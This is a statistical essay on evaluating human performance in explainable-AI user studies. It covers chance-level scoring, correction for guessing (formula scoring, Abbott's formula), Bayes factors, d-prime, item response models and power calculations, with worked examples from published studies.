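Researchers sometimes count how many participants scored above the chance level and treat all of them as having beaten chance. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) asked 300 people to make 50 predictions each. Half predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend, and half whether a person had a high income. Some got no help, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an explanation. Every question had two options, and the researchers describe the 270 participants (90 percent) who got more than half of the questions right as performing above chance.

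But a guesser will also get more than half of 50 questions right about 44 percent of the time. (The figure is below 50 percent because guessers sometimes get exactly 25 right.) A participant needs at least 32 right answers, or 64 percent, to do significantly better than guessing. The average score was 65.65 percent with a standard deviation of 10.92 points, so if the scores roughly followed a bell curve, about 60 percent of participants reached that threshold.

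The other 40 percent were not necessarily guessing. A better estimate starts from the 30 people who scored 50 percent or less. Guessers score that low about 56 percent of the time, so if all 30 were guessing, we would expect about 54 guessers in total, including 24 among the 270 who scored higher. If some of the 30 knew something, there were fewer. So at most about 18 percent of participants were guessing throughout, apart from the effect of luck in any single study.

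Participants' comments about their strategies can also help identify guessing. Sixty-nine people left the question about strategy blank or wrote something that made no sense, and their average accuracy was close to chance. Some of them probably made little effort. Such responses give a reason to suspect guessing that does not depend on the score.

The group as a whole was clearly not guessing, since its average of 65.65 percent across 300 people is about 25 standard errors above 50 percent. But this is little evidence that the explanations helped. People who predicted reoffending without any AI averaged 63.7 percent, and adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing the AI's prediction alone.

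Confidence also tracked accuracy more closely in this study than with the Ms. Pacman heatmaps. The same person tended to be more accurate when more confident, with a correlation of 0.48. This may be because participants learned after every answer whether they were right, and could adjust their confidence.

### When a failed test is not proof of guessing

A test that finds no significant difference from chance does not prove that participants were guessing, though it is often taken as proof. This mistake can be serious in research on unconscious learning, whose central claim depends on participants doing no better than chance.

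In a typical experiment, people search for a letter T among many L's. Some layouts repeat, and people gradually find the T faster in those. Afterwards they take a short test in which they say which layouts they have seen before. If they do not score significantly better than chance, researchers conclude that the learning was unconscious.

*Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) reviewed 73 studies of this kind, with 181 such tests. The result was significant in 21.5 percent of the tests, compared with the 5 percent or so expected if nobody had recognised anything. The other 78.5 percent seem to support the claim, but the samples were small. The median was 16 people, and a study of that size would detect the average effect, 0.31 standard deviations above chance, only about 21 percent of the time, which is almost exactly how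 often the published tests were significant.

Even the non-significant results were above chance when combined. *Regressive research* counts 67 of these experiments, each reported as showing that participants were unaware of what they had learned. The average effect was 0.16 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.22.

Vadillo and colleagues found no sign that the pattern arose because journals preferred to publish significant results. If it had, many of the significant results should have come from small studies, where luck produces large effects more easily. Instead, significant results were more common in tests with more questions. In one earlier experiment they cite, participants' scores did not differ significantly from chance on 24 questions but did on 96.

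Vadillo and colleagues also simulated people who recognise two of twelve repeated layouts and guess on everything else. These people say "seen before" for about 58 percent of the repeated layouts and 50 percent of the new ones. A short test with a few participants will often fail to detect that they recognise any layouts.

The same can happen in the robot study. If twenty people answer one question each and five are right, the score is exactly 25 percent, but the confidence interval runs from 9 to 49 percent. In the know-or-guess model, a score of 49 percent would mean that almost a third of them knew the answer. For the Ms. Pacman heatmaps, the interval ends at 27 percent, which corresponds to only 3 percent of participants knowing the answer. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that hardly anyone learned to identify the goals, provided the answers were roughly independent and nobody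 was learning something false. Equivalence testing uses the same reasoning with a margin chosen in advance.

Using individual scores to sort people into guessers and non-guessers is even riskier. About 37 percent of people who know two of the ten robot answers will score three or less, as will most guessers. *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* criticises researchers who remove everyone who shows signs of awareness and treat the rest as unaware. The awareness tests are so unreliable that many of the remaining people probably know something.

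### What a Bayes factor adds

A Bayes factor can provide evidence for or against guessing, whereas a p-value can only provide evidence against it. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. By convention, a factor above 3 is substantial evidence for the first hypothesis, and a factor above 10 is strong evidence.

If the twenty people who answer one question each are all guessing, the probability of exactly five right answers is 20.2 percent. The alternative hypothesis has to specify how well people might do if they are not all guessing. If it treats every true accuracy from 25 to 100 percent as equally likely, the probability of exactly five right answers, averaged over these accuracies, is 3.6 percent. The Bayes factor is 20.2 divided by 3.6, or about 5.6 in favour of guessing.

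Much of this apparently substantial evidence comes from the alternative hypothesis's implausible assumption that accuracies of 80 or 90 percent are as likely as 30 percent. If the alternative covers only accuracies from 25 to 40 percent, the average probability of the observed score is 14.9 percent and the Bayes factor falls to about 1.4, so even a score exactly at chance is almost no evidence that people were guessing.

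Larger studies can give clearer results. For the Ms. Pacman heatmaps, the Bayes factor is about 53 in favour of guessing under the wide alternative and about 11 under the narrow one, if the answers were independent. For the next-action descriptions, it is 3.2 in favour of guessing under the wide alternative, but 1.5 in favour of some knowledge under the narrow one. The next-action data therefore hardly distinguish guessing from a little knowledge, although a researcher might have claimed from the one-sided p-value of 0.049 that the descriptions worked. Researchers should choose the alternative before they see the data, based on how much they expect an explanation to teach.

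Vadillo and colleagues calculated Bayes factors for 96 of the awareness tests. Most favoured guessing, but none did so strongly, and several strongly favoured awareness. Bayes factors can also mislead. Lublinsky and colleagues simulated samples in which three quarters of the people guessed and one quarter knew enough to do slightly better than chance. Under several of the conditions they tried, more than 20 percent of the samples gave substantial evidence that everyone was guessing, with both of their Bayesian tests.

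## Correcting scores for guessing

In the know-or-guess model, raw accuracy is g + (1 − g)s, where g is the chance level. Solving this for the knowing share s gives the **corrected score**:

corrected score = (raw accuracy − g) / (1 − g).

The correction rescales scores so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 100 percent. In the robot study, the 55 percent score with explanation A becomes (55 − 25) / 75, or 40 percent, and the 40 percent score with explanation B becomes 20 percent. A group that scored 22.5 percent would get a corrected score of −3.3 percent. Luck easily produces a slightly negative score. Twenty people who guess on all ten questions will average 22.5 percent or less in almost one study out of four.

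### Exams, insecticides and food tasting

Examiners know the correction as a marking rule, R − W/(k − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and k the number of options. If someone answers all n questions, W equals n − R, and the rule gives

R − (n − R)/(k − 1) = (kR − n)/(k − 1) = n × (R/n − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

On four-option questions, the number of right answers minus a third of the number of wrong answers equals the corrected score for uniform guessing times the number of questions. A participant with six right and four wrong answers gets 6 − 4/3, or 4.67 points out of ten, which is a corrected score of 46.7 percent.

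The rule dates from the early 1900s, according to *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring*. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains that with four options, a guesser gets about one answer right for every three wrong, so taking off a point for every three wrong answers cancels the expected gain. Frary considers "correction for guessing" a bad name because the rule removes only the average gain from guessing, and someone who guesses unusually well still scores higher than someone who guesses badly.

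The rule changes people's ranking only if some of them skip questions. In Frary's example, a person with 25 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 13 blanks on a five-option test gets 25 − 12/4, or 22 points. Lord rejected the know-or-guess model but justified the rule on other grounds. He argued that if people skip exactly the questions on which they would have guessed at random, their corrected scores measure ability more precisely than the number of right answers does, because luck affects them less. The gain may be modest. Lord had calculated in *Formula Scoring and Validity* (1962) that giving up the rule usually reduces a test's validity only a little, although the same loss can look larger when expressed as a number of questions.

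It is also unclear whether people skip only the questions they would have to guess on. Cross and Frary found in 1977 that people did better than chance when they had to answer questions they had earlier skipped, but Angoff and Schrader concluded in 1984 that they did not. Lord's argument does not apply to studies where participants must answer every question, such as Hase and Bansal's.

Toxicologists have a similar problem because some treated insects would have died without the poison. Abbott's formula, proposed in *A method of computing the effectiveness of an insecticide* (Abbott, 1925), corrects for this. In percentages, it is (T − C) / (100 − C), where T is the mortality among treated insects and C, which takes the place of g, is the mortality among untreated ones. *Laboratory evaluation of the efficacy of deltamethrin-laced attractive toxic sugar bait formulation*, a study of poisoned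 bait for mosquitoes, applied the formula if 5 to 20 percent of the untreated mosquitoes died and repeated the experiment if more did. Even a four-option question, with a 25 percent chance of a correct guess, would exceed that 20 percent limit.

The formula magnifies small differences when the baseline is high. Nouri-Aiin and Görres (2021), in *Biocontrol of invasive pheretimoid earthworms using Beauveria bassiana*, tested a fungus against earthworms. In one trial, 59 percent of the worms treated with a commercial product died, compared with 71 percent of untreated worms. The difference was not significant, but Abbott's formula would give a corrected mortality of −41 percent.

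Food scientists use the correction when they test whether people can taste a difference between products. Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, calls the corrected score the proportion of discriminators. If 10 of 15 tasters correctly pick the sweetest of three samples, the corrected score is 50 percent. Christensen finds the scale useful, though he does not believe that half of the tasters always notice the difference while the other half always guess.

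When a group scores below chance, Christensen's software reports a corrected score of zero. Researchers should not do this with individual scores, because it inflates the average. If everyone in the robot study guessed and the researcher replaced each negative corrected score with zero, the average would be about 7.5 percent.

### Why the correction does not make a difference easier to detect

Suppose two conditions have the same chance level and average raw accuracies of p₁ and p₂. The difference between their corrected scores is

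(p₁ − g)/(1 − g) − (p₂ − g)/(1 − g) = (p₁ − p₂)/(1 − g).

The correction therefore divides the difference by 1 − g. It also divides the distance between any two participants' scores by 1 − g, so the standard error of the difference (SE) becomes SE/(1 − g). A test statistic is the difference divided by its standard error:

[(p₁ − p₂)/(1 − g)] / [SE/(1 − g)] = (p₁ − p₂)/SE.

The factor cancels in the test statistic, so correcting the scores changes neither the p-value nor the power. The same is true of rank-based tests, because the correction does not change anyone's rank.

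In the robot study, with 200 independent answers per group, the raw difference is 15 points with a standard error of 4.9. After correction, it is 20 points with a standard error of 6.6. The correction reverses the shrinkage caused by guessing but doesn't remove the noise. It increases the difference and the standard error by the same factor, so the test statistic stays at 3.04.

Researchers can mistakenly get a smaller p-value from corrected scores. Suppose each participant answered only three questions, and the two groups got 33 and 24 of their 60 answers right, a difference with a p-value of about 0.10. The corrected scores are 40 and 20 percent, so a researcher might conclude that the groups knew 24 and 12 of the 60 answers and compare those numbers instead, which would lower the p-value to 0.014. This calculation is wrong because it treats 24 and 12 as observed counts, when they are estimates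 that still contain all the luck in the original answers.

### What the correction is good for

Correcting for guessing helps compare tasks with different numbers of options. In the study by Baer and colleagues, participants shown fully correct heatmaps answered 69 percent of two-option questions correctly. In the Ms. Pacman study, participants shown videos answered 53 percent of four-option questions correctly. After correction, both scores are about 38 percent. The tasks were too different for this to show that the explanations were equally good, but the raw gap of 16 points is not evidence that the heatmaps were better.

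If a test mixes two-option and four-option questions, the researcher can correct each answer separately. Frary gives one point for a right answer and −1/(k − 1) for a wrong one, where k is the number of options. A right answer then scores 2 points more than a wrong one on a two-option question, but only 1.33 more on a four-option question. The questions that are easiest to guess get the most weight, which makes the total noisier than it needs to be. Correcting a mixed test this way can change the result of a significance test, and not necessarily for the better.

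Corrected scores also make the size of an effect easier to interpret. If chance accuracy is 25 percent, an increase in raw accuracy from 40 to 55 percent is a relative improvement of about a third, but the estimated share of answers that participants knew doubles from 20 to 40 percent. Someone deciding whether to provide the explanation will probably care more about the change in that share.

A third use is fitting a curve, for example of accuracy against the correctness of a heatmap. On a two-option task, the curve should level off at 50 percent instead of continuing towards zero. Toxicologists needed similar curves for mortality at different doses, and *The application of the probit method to toxicity test data* (Finney, 1944) dealt with data adjusted for deaths among untreated animals. Building the 50 percent floor into the curve is usually better than correcting the scores first, because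 some corrected scores will be negative and an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent cannot fit them.

### When the corrected score misleads

The corrected score gives credit for partial knowledge. Frary describes someone who does not know the answer to any of 15 four-option questions but can rule out one wrong option on each. Guessing among the other three, this person will get about five right, for a corrected score of 5 − 10/3, or 1.67 points (11 percent). As with the locked doors on the robot's map, they deserve that credit only if they needed the explanation to rule out the options.

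False beliefs can hide real learning. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (1980) proves that misinformed people always have lower expected scores than people who know nothing. Suppose one explanation teaches people 40 percent of the answers and makes them confidently wrong about another 30 percent. If they guess the rest on four-option questions, they will score 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.25, or 47.5 percent, on average. A second explanation that teaches 30 percent of the answers and misleads nobody gives the same average, 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25. Both corrected scores are 30 percent, so anyone relying on the robot couldn't tell from them which explanation had misled people.

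The correction is least accurate when the explanations change how people guess. Suppose again that the robot takes the shortest route in six of the ten questions. Explanation A teaches people only 10 percent of the answers, but it makes short routes stand out, so people choose the shortest route whenever they don't know the answer. Explanation B teaches 40 percent of the answers, and people guess uniformly on the rest. In both groups, the known answers are spread evenly over the questions.

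| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| True knowing share | 10% | 40% |
| Accuracy when the shortest route is right | 100% | 55% |
| Accuracy when another route is right | 10% | 55% |
| Raw accuracy on all ten questions | 64% | 55% |
| Corrected score, assuming g = 25% | 52% | 40% |

Explanation A taught people far less, yet its raw score is 9 points higher, and the correction widens this false lead to 12 points. With the right chance level of 60 percent, explanation A's corrected score would be 10 percent. The researcher cannot work out that level from the average score. A no-explanation control would not help either, because people picked up the habit from the explanation. The researcher can find the problem by splitting the questions into those where the shortest route is right and those where it is wrong, as in the table.

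A control group can still provide a baseline for habits that people bring with them. If a group without explanations scores 40 percent and people with explanation A score 55 percent, Abbott's formula gives (55 − 40) / 60, or 25 percent. Explanation A closed a quarter of the gap between the control group and a perfect score. This baseline is itself an estimate, however. Nouri-Aiin and Görres use a formula that allows for its uncertainty:

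variance of the corrected score = [V₁ + ((1 − T)/(1 − C))² × V₀] / (1 − C)²,

where T and C are the two groups' averages as proportions, and V₁ and V₀ are the squared standard errors of those averages. With 200 independent answers in each group, the standard error of the 25 percent is 7.3 points. It would be only 5.9 if the baseline were known exactly.

### Logistic models with a floor at chance

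Instead of correcting the scores, a researcher can put the chance level into the statistical model. The probability of a right answer then becomes

P = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−η)),

where η is the log odds of knowing the answer. As in the mixed-effects model described earlier, η can include terms for the condition, the person and the question. The researcher fixes g in advance, usually at 1/k. Because this adds nothing to estimate, the model needs about as many participants as an ordinary logistic model, although its estimates become very uncertain when scores are close to chance. It assumes that g is correct and the same in every condition. It also cannot represent a true accuracy below g, so it treats people who learned something false as if they had learned nothing.

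If the model contains only a term for the condition, adding a guessing floor does little to help detect a difference, because the model describes the same two accuracies on another scale. The floor matters more when researchers ask whether an explanation works better on some questions than on others. In the earlier example with three rules, an ordinary logistic model made explanation A seem to help more on simple questions than on hard ones. With a floor at 25 percent, the effects in log odds become 0.98 on simple questions and 2.14 on hard ones, so the interaction is still misleading, but explanation A now seems to help more on hard questions.

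### Estimating the floor from the data

The **three-parameter logistic model**, which is common in educational testing, gives every question its own floor:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker people. The guessing parameter c is the probability that someone with extremely low ability answers correctly. Setting c to zero gives the two-parameter model. If all questions also have the same a, the result is the one-parameter, or Rasch, model.

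A separate floor for each question is attractive because questions with the same number of options are not equally easy to guess. *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory* (2010) applies the model to a multiple-choice physics test and estimates the floor c at zero for one question, probably because one wrong option is so tempting that weak students almost always choose it.

The three-parameter model needs far more people than most studies of explanations have. Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, cite the usual advice of 500 people for the two-parameter model and 1,000 for the three-parameter model. In their simulations, samples of fewer than 100 gave inadequate estimates. Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *Expectation-Maximization-Maximization*, cite Thissen and Wainer's much higher estimate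 that ordinary maximum likelihood estimation needs about 10,000 people to give acceptable standard errors, and up to a million for some questions. The difference is probably partly because researchers often add prior assumptions about the guessing parameter, c, which stabilize the estimates without adding any information from participants.

In educational testing, the guessing floor, c, is usually hard to estimate because doing so requires test-takers who know very little. *Sequential Estimation in Item Calibration with A Two-Stage Design* (2012) notes that such people are rare in practice. Asking more questions does not help much, because each question has its own floor and the answers to other questions carry no information about it (*An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, 2026).

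Studies of explanations often have plenty of people who know very little, but too few people overall. If people in the robot study know 30 percent of the answers on average, about 28 of the 40 participants will guess on any one question. Even if the researcher knew which 28, the 95 percent margin of error for that question's floor would be about 16 percentage points. The researcher doesn't know who guessed, so an average score of 55 percent could mean that people knew 40 percent of the answers and guessed the rest with a 25 percent success rate, or that they knew 10 percent and guessed the rest with a 50 percent success rate. The researcher can separate these cases only by using the pattern of answers across people and questions, which a small study shows very roughly.

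Researchers with larger samples also tend to simplify their models. In the *Italian adaptation and validation of the International Cognitive Ability Resource*, the three-parameter model fitted the data best, but the researchers chose the one-parameter model because they doubted they could estimate the guessing parameters reliably from their sample. In *Measuring visual ability in linguistically diverse populations*, separate guessing parameters caused estimation problems, so the researchers used a single one for all questions.

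Another option is to fix c at 1/k. Zheng and colleagues object that this is only a rough guess. For a small study, it is still better than a very imprecise estimate, provided the researcher repeats the analysis with other plausible values. In the robot study, these should include the score someone would get by favouring short routes. If the conclusion depends on the value chosen, the data cannot support it without better evidence about how people guess.

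### d-prime and choosing among several options

Signal detection theory offers a different account of wrong answers, in which nobody switches between knowing and guessing. Each option gives the participant an impression of how likely it is to be right, and these impressions vary randomly. The right option makes a stronger impression on average, and the participant picks whichever option feels strongest. **d-prime** (d′) is the average advantage of the right option, measured in standard deviations of the random variation. With m options, the probability of a correct choice is

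P = ∫ φ(z − d′) Φ(z)^(m − 1) dz,

where z runs over all possible strengths of the right option's impression, φ is the bell curve and Φ(z) is the probability that a given wrong option makes a weaker impression than z. If d′ is zero, the result is 1/m. With two options, the formula simplifies to Φ(d′/√2).

This model allows for partial knowledge, which the know-or-guess model does not. The two models therefore give different predictions of what people would score with a different number of options. The table shows predicted scores with two options, based on the robot study's results with four.

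| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy, four options | 55% | 40% |
| Corrected score | 40% | 20% |
| d′ | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Predicted accuracy with two options, know-or-guess | 70% | 60% |
| Predicted accuracy with two options, d′ | 76% | 64% |

A score of 70 percent on two options equals a score of 55 percent on four after correcting for guessing, but the four-option result is better when measured by d′, at 0.99 against 0.74. The choice of model therefore matters most for comparisons between tasks, which are also the main reason to convert the scores. A researcher could test which model fits better by giving comparable people the same questions in both formats.

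d′ can be calculated from a single accuracy, so it needs no minimum sample, but it is no more precise than the accuracy behind it. For the 10 out of 15 tasters who picked the sweetest sample, Christensen obtains a d′ of 1.12, with an interval from 0.28 to 2.00. A perfect score gives an infinite d′, which is awkward in a study with three questions per person. Linander developed models that estimate differences between people and products on the d′ scale, so researchers do not have to calculate a separate d′ for each person.

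The formula also assumes that people have no preference for particular options and that all wrong options are equally tempting. It suits tasks where participants see four routes side by side better than tasks where they see a single curve and predict whether the AI will call it A or B. With a single curve, a participant can favour A throughout, so the researcher has to estimate that preference separately by comparing how often people answer A when it is right and when it is wrong.

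## How many participants and questions a comparison needs

Correcting scores for guessing does not make a difference between explanations easier to detect. Researchers can estimate before a study how much data they need to detect one. The amount depends on the size of the difference, how easy the questions are to guess, and how similar each person's answers are to one another.

### Counting independent answers

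The calculation is simplest if all answers are independent, for example because each participant answers only one question. If the true accuracies in two conditions are p₁ and p₂, each condition needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80 percent power, z₂ is 0.84, which makes the first factor about 7.85. The expression in square brackets measures how much the answers vary by luck. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so a study needs roughly four times as many answers to detect a difference half as large.

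In the robot study, accuracies were 55 and 40 percent. With four options, that corresponds to participants knowing 40 and 20 percent of the answers and guessing the rest. For these accuracies, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.2475 + 0.24) / 0.15², or about 170 answers per condition. The table also covers a smaller effect, where participants learn only 30 percent of the answers from explanation A.

| Answer format | Answers per condition, knowing shares of 40% and 20% | Answers per condition, knowing shares of 30% and 20% |
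|---|---|---|
| Free response, no lucky guesses | 79 | 290 |
| Four options | 170 | 683 |
| Two options | 353 | 1,468 |

The number of answers needed increases from row to row mostly because guessing narrows the gap in raw accuracy. For the larger effect, this alone would multiply the 79 answers by 1.8 with four options and by 4 with two. The rest of the increase comes from luck, which affects scores near 50 percent more than scores near 0 or 100.

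### From answers to people

Ten people who answer 17 questions each provide less information than 170 people who answer one. The **design effect** is the factor by which clustering increases the number of answers a study needs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of questions per person and r is the correlation between one person's answers to different questions. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 170 answers become 323, which takes 33 people per condition instead of 17. The smaller effect would take 130 people per condition with four options and 279 with two.

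Researchers can estimate r from the spread of scores in a similar study. In the heatmap experiment by Baer and colleagues, scores with fully correct heatmaps had a standard deviation of 23.7 percentage points. If each person's 20 answers had been independent, the standard deviation would have been about 10.3 points. Squaring the ratio of these two figures gives the design effect, about 5.3, which implies an r of 0.22. The same calculation gives 0.09 for the 85-percent-correct heatmaps, 0.02 for the 70-percent ones and 0.01 for the 55-percent ones.

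The correlation r is highest when an explanation works for some people and not for others, because someone who has understood the rule will do better than a guesser on almost every question, while two guessers differ only by luck. A researcher who takes r from a pilot study in which nobody learned much will underestimate r and plan too small a study.

Asking each person more questions helps a lot at first and then hardly at all, because later answers mostly confirm whether that person understood the explanation. If the correlation (r) between a person's answers is 0.1, even unlimited questions would provide only as much information per person as ten independent answers (1/r). The table shows how many people the robot study needs in each condition to collect the equivalent of 170 independent answers.

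| Questions per person | People per condition, r = 0.1 | People per condition, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 170 |
| 5 | 48 | 62 |
| 10 | 33 | 48 |
| 20 | 25 | 41 |
| 50 | 21 | 37 |
| No limit | 17 | 34 |

If the correlation between a participant's answers is 0.1, a study that asks each participant ten questions instead of one needs 137 fewer people per condition. Increasing the number of questions from ten to 50 reduces the requirement by only 12 more, and answering that many questions may tire participants.

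### What a handful of questions can support

When a study has very few questions, an explanation's measured benefit also depends on which questions the researcher wrote, and recruiting more people cannot solve this. Explanation A may help a lot with questions about crowds and not at all with questions about stairs. If both groups answer the same ten questions, a hard question does little harm to the comparison because it lowers both averages.

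Suppose the benefit averages 15 points over all the questions the researcher might have asked, and varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average benefit on ten questions will typically be off by 20/√10, or 6.3 points. Even with unlimited participants, a test that treats the ten questions as a sample from all possible ones would detect the benefit only about 66 percent of the time. With four questions this falls to 32 percent, and with 40 it is above 99 percent. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014) argue in *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* that, if the number of stimuli is fixed, power usually levels off below 100 percent as the number of participants grows.

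*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compares automatic quality scores for explanations with people's ratings of them, so each explanation is one data point. With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study had 80 percent power only for correlations of about 0.5 or more. More raters would have made each explanation's average rating more precise but would not have added data points. The paper argues that an automatic score with a correlation below 0.3 would be of little practical use anyway. That is reasonable, but correlations between 0.3 and 0.5 could be useful, and the study would often have missed them.

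An easy remedy is to give different people different questions. In *OpenHEXAI*, an open-source framework for running user studies of explanations, Ma, Lai and colleagues (2024) drew 200 cases from each of two datasets and showed each participant a random 20 of them. With about 30 people per condition, each case received about three judgements per condition, too few to show anything about a single case. But the averages covered ten times as many cases as if everyone had seen the same 20.

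### Power by simulation

The formulas above assume one correlation for everybody and the same chance level for every question. A simulation can drop both assumptions, and it makes the researcher write down how people are supposed to learn and guess:

1. Choose the number of people per condition, the number of questions and the answer key.
2. Decide how knowledge varies within each condition. Everyone might learn a little, or some people might learn everything and the rest nothing.
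3. Create the answers. For each simulated person and question, draw at random whether the person knows the answer. If not, draw a guess, either uniformly or with a habit such as favouring short routes.
4. Analyse the simulated data with exactly the test planned for the real data.
5. Repeat this several thousand times. The share of simulated studies with a significant result is the power.

With 2,000 repetitions, an estimate near 80 percent has a margin of error of just under 2 percentage points. The researcher should also run the simulation with no difference between the conditions. If many more than 5 percent of those simulated studies show a significant difference, the planned test is unsuitable, perhaps because it treats answers from the same person as independent.

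The second step matters most. In each row below, the groups in the robot study average 55 and 40 percent on ten four-option questions. For cases this simple, a formula gives nearly the same result as a simulation.

| How people learn from explanations A and B | People per condition for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Everyone learns four answers from A, or two from B | about 10 |
| Half the people learn 80% of the answers from A, or 40% from B, and the rest learn nothing | about 53 |
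| 40% of people learn everything from A, or 20% from B, and the rest learn nothing | about 88 |

A researcher who does not know which pattern to expect should plan for one of the last two. In the last pattern, adding questions would barely help, because the study in effect counts how many people understood the robot. Even with unlimited questions, it would need 79 people per condition, the same as the number of free-response answers in the first table.

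### How researchers choose their sample sizes

Most user studies of AI explanations do not justify their sample size. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, examined 220 user studies published between 2012 and 2022 and found a justification in only 26, or about 12 percent. They counted any effort before data collection to obtain an adequate sample, such as a power analysis, a rule of thumb like following earlier studies, a practical limit such as money, or, in interview studies, recruiting until no new ideas came up. Because a limited budget counted as a justification, fewer than 26 studies may have had a good one.

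Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis. Some researchers may have done one without mentioning it, though Peters and Carman consider this unlikely because a power analysis makes a paper look stronger. They note that a quick pilot study may not need one, but only 11 of the 220 studies were presented as preliminary or exploratory.

About two thirds of the 220 papers drew conclusions about people or users in general. Among the quantitative studies, those with such broad conclusions did not have significantly larger samples (p = 0.061), and Peters and Carman infer that many of the conclusions lacked support. The p-value is weak evidence for that, since it fell to 0.027 when they excluded papers without peer review. A better reason to doubt the conclusions is that 127 of the 150 papers with broad conclusions did not justify their sample size. A large sample would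 not have been enough either, because paid online workers, for example, may not represent people in general however many of them take part.

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviews 121 studies with between 3 and 680 participants. The average was 95, and 81 of the studies had fewer than 100. Splitting 95 people evenly between two conditions gives about 47 per condition. If each person answers ten questions, with a correlation of 0.1 among their answers, that is enough to distinguish knowing shares of 40 and 20 percent with four answer options (which takes 33 people per condition) but not with two (68). It is not enough to distinguish 30 from 20 percent in any format, since even free responses would require 56 people per condition.

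Some recent studies calculate how many participants they need, usually with G\*Power, a free calculator. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), in which each participant made ten loan decisions, used it to calculate that it needed 244 people. *Explanation Navigator* assumed a "medium" effect and calculated that it needed 53 people in each of six conditions. Both used calculations for an analysis of variance (ANOVA), a test of whether several group averages differ. This is much better than no calculation, but it does not account for how many options a question has or how many questions each person answers.

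A "medium" effect can also mean very different gaps in scores. For two groups, it is a gap of half a standard deviation. If everyone in the robot study is close to guessing, scores have a standard deviation of about 14 points, so a medium effect is 7 points. If 40 percent of people understand everything and the rest guess, the standard deviation is about 38 points, so a medium effect is 19 points. Researchers who plan in percentage points have to state which gap they mean.

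### When scores spread more than planned

Baer and colleagues planned to detect a drop of 8.6 percentage points with 50 people per condition and a one-sided test. Their calculation used a standard deviation of 17.3 points. They got this figure, which they called conservative, by assuming that any accuracy between 35 and 95 percent was equally likely.

The assumption was reasonable for scores that vary smoothly, but too optimistic for scores that form two clusters. Given the spreads in the first comparison, between fully correct and 85-percent-correct heatmaps, the study could detect a drop of about 10.3 points or more. Detecting a drop of 8.6 points would have taken about 74 people per condition.

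The larger spread also made it harder to rule out a drop of 10 points. If the two kinds of heatmap were equally good, the chance of ruling it out falls from the planned 89 percent to about 78 percent with the observed spreads. Scores varied so little with the two least correct kinds of heatmap that the same number of people could detect a difference of about 6.4 points between them. But scores for both were near chance, so there was hardly any difference to detect.

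A simulation in which half the participants learn the rule perfectly and the others guess would have shown the risk in advance. On 20 two-option questions, the participants' scores would have a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. With that spread in both conditions, a study with 50 people per condition can detect a drop of 13 points, but it would need about 115 per condition to detect a drop of 8.6 points.

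### Nine conditions for 136 people

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, tested explanations of a language model's answers to reading questions. The 136 participants each judged whether eight answers were correct. Four were right and four wrong, so guessing at random or accepting every answer would score 50 percent on average. Each of the nine conditions had at least 15 people. Five conditions compared heatmaps with two controls on one set of questions, and the other four compared text explanations with two controls on another set.

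Accuracy ranged from 72 to 81 percent in the heatmap family and from 68 to 77 percent in the text family. Neither set of differences was significant (p = 0.28 and p = 0.33). With 120 judgements in most conditions and accuracy of about 75 percent, the study had 80 percent power to detect a difference of about 16 points between two conditions if all judgements were independent. If one person's judgements had a correlation of 0.1, the detectable difference would rise to about 20 points. On a two-option task, that corresponds to a 40-point difference in the share of answers participants knew rather than guessed. Adding a Bonferroni correction for the ten possible pairs in the heatmap family would raise the detectable difference in accuracy to about 27 points.

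Even these figures overstate what the study could detect, because participants were right about 95 percent of the time when the AI was right, which left little room for differences on half of the questions. An explanation that helps people catch mistakes could improve accuracy only on the AI's wrong answers, where participants were right about 52 percent of the time. Each person judged four wrong answers, which gave about 60 judgements per condition, enough to detect a difference of about 26 points at best. All participants in a family judged answers to the same questions, so a result about catching mistakes would also have depended on only four questions.

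Pafla and colleagues nevertheless try to explain why accuracy was highest with integrated gradients, a method for computing heatmaps, even though people found its heatmaps unhelpful. They suggest that the unhelpful heatmaps made people check the AI's answers more carefully. This may be true, but accuracy was 80.8 percent with these heatmaps and 79.2 percent without any. It was 9 points higher with them than in a control condition that highlighted only the AI's answer. In a study of this size, luck could easily produce either difference.

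With 136 people, Pafla and colleagues had too few participants to test accuracy across nine conditions. Detecting a difference between 70 and 80 percent would have required about 62 people per condition, or 558 in total. With only three conditions, the same 136 people would have been enough to detect a difference of about 12 points. The study also measured trust, satisfaction, time and perceived helpfulness, and some of these differed enough between conditions to be detected with small groups.

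### 154 participants or 22,395

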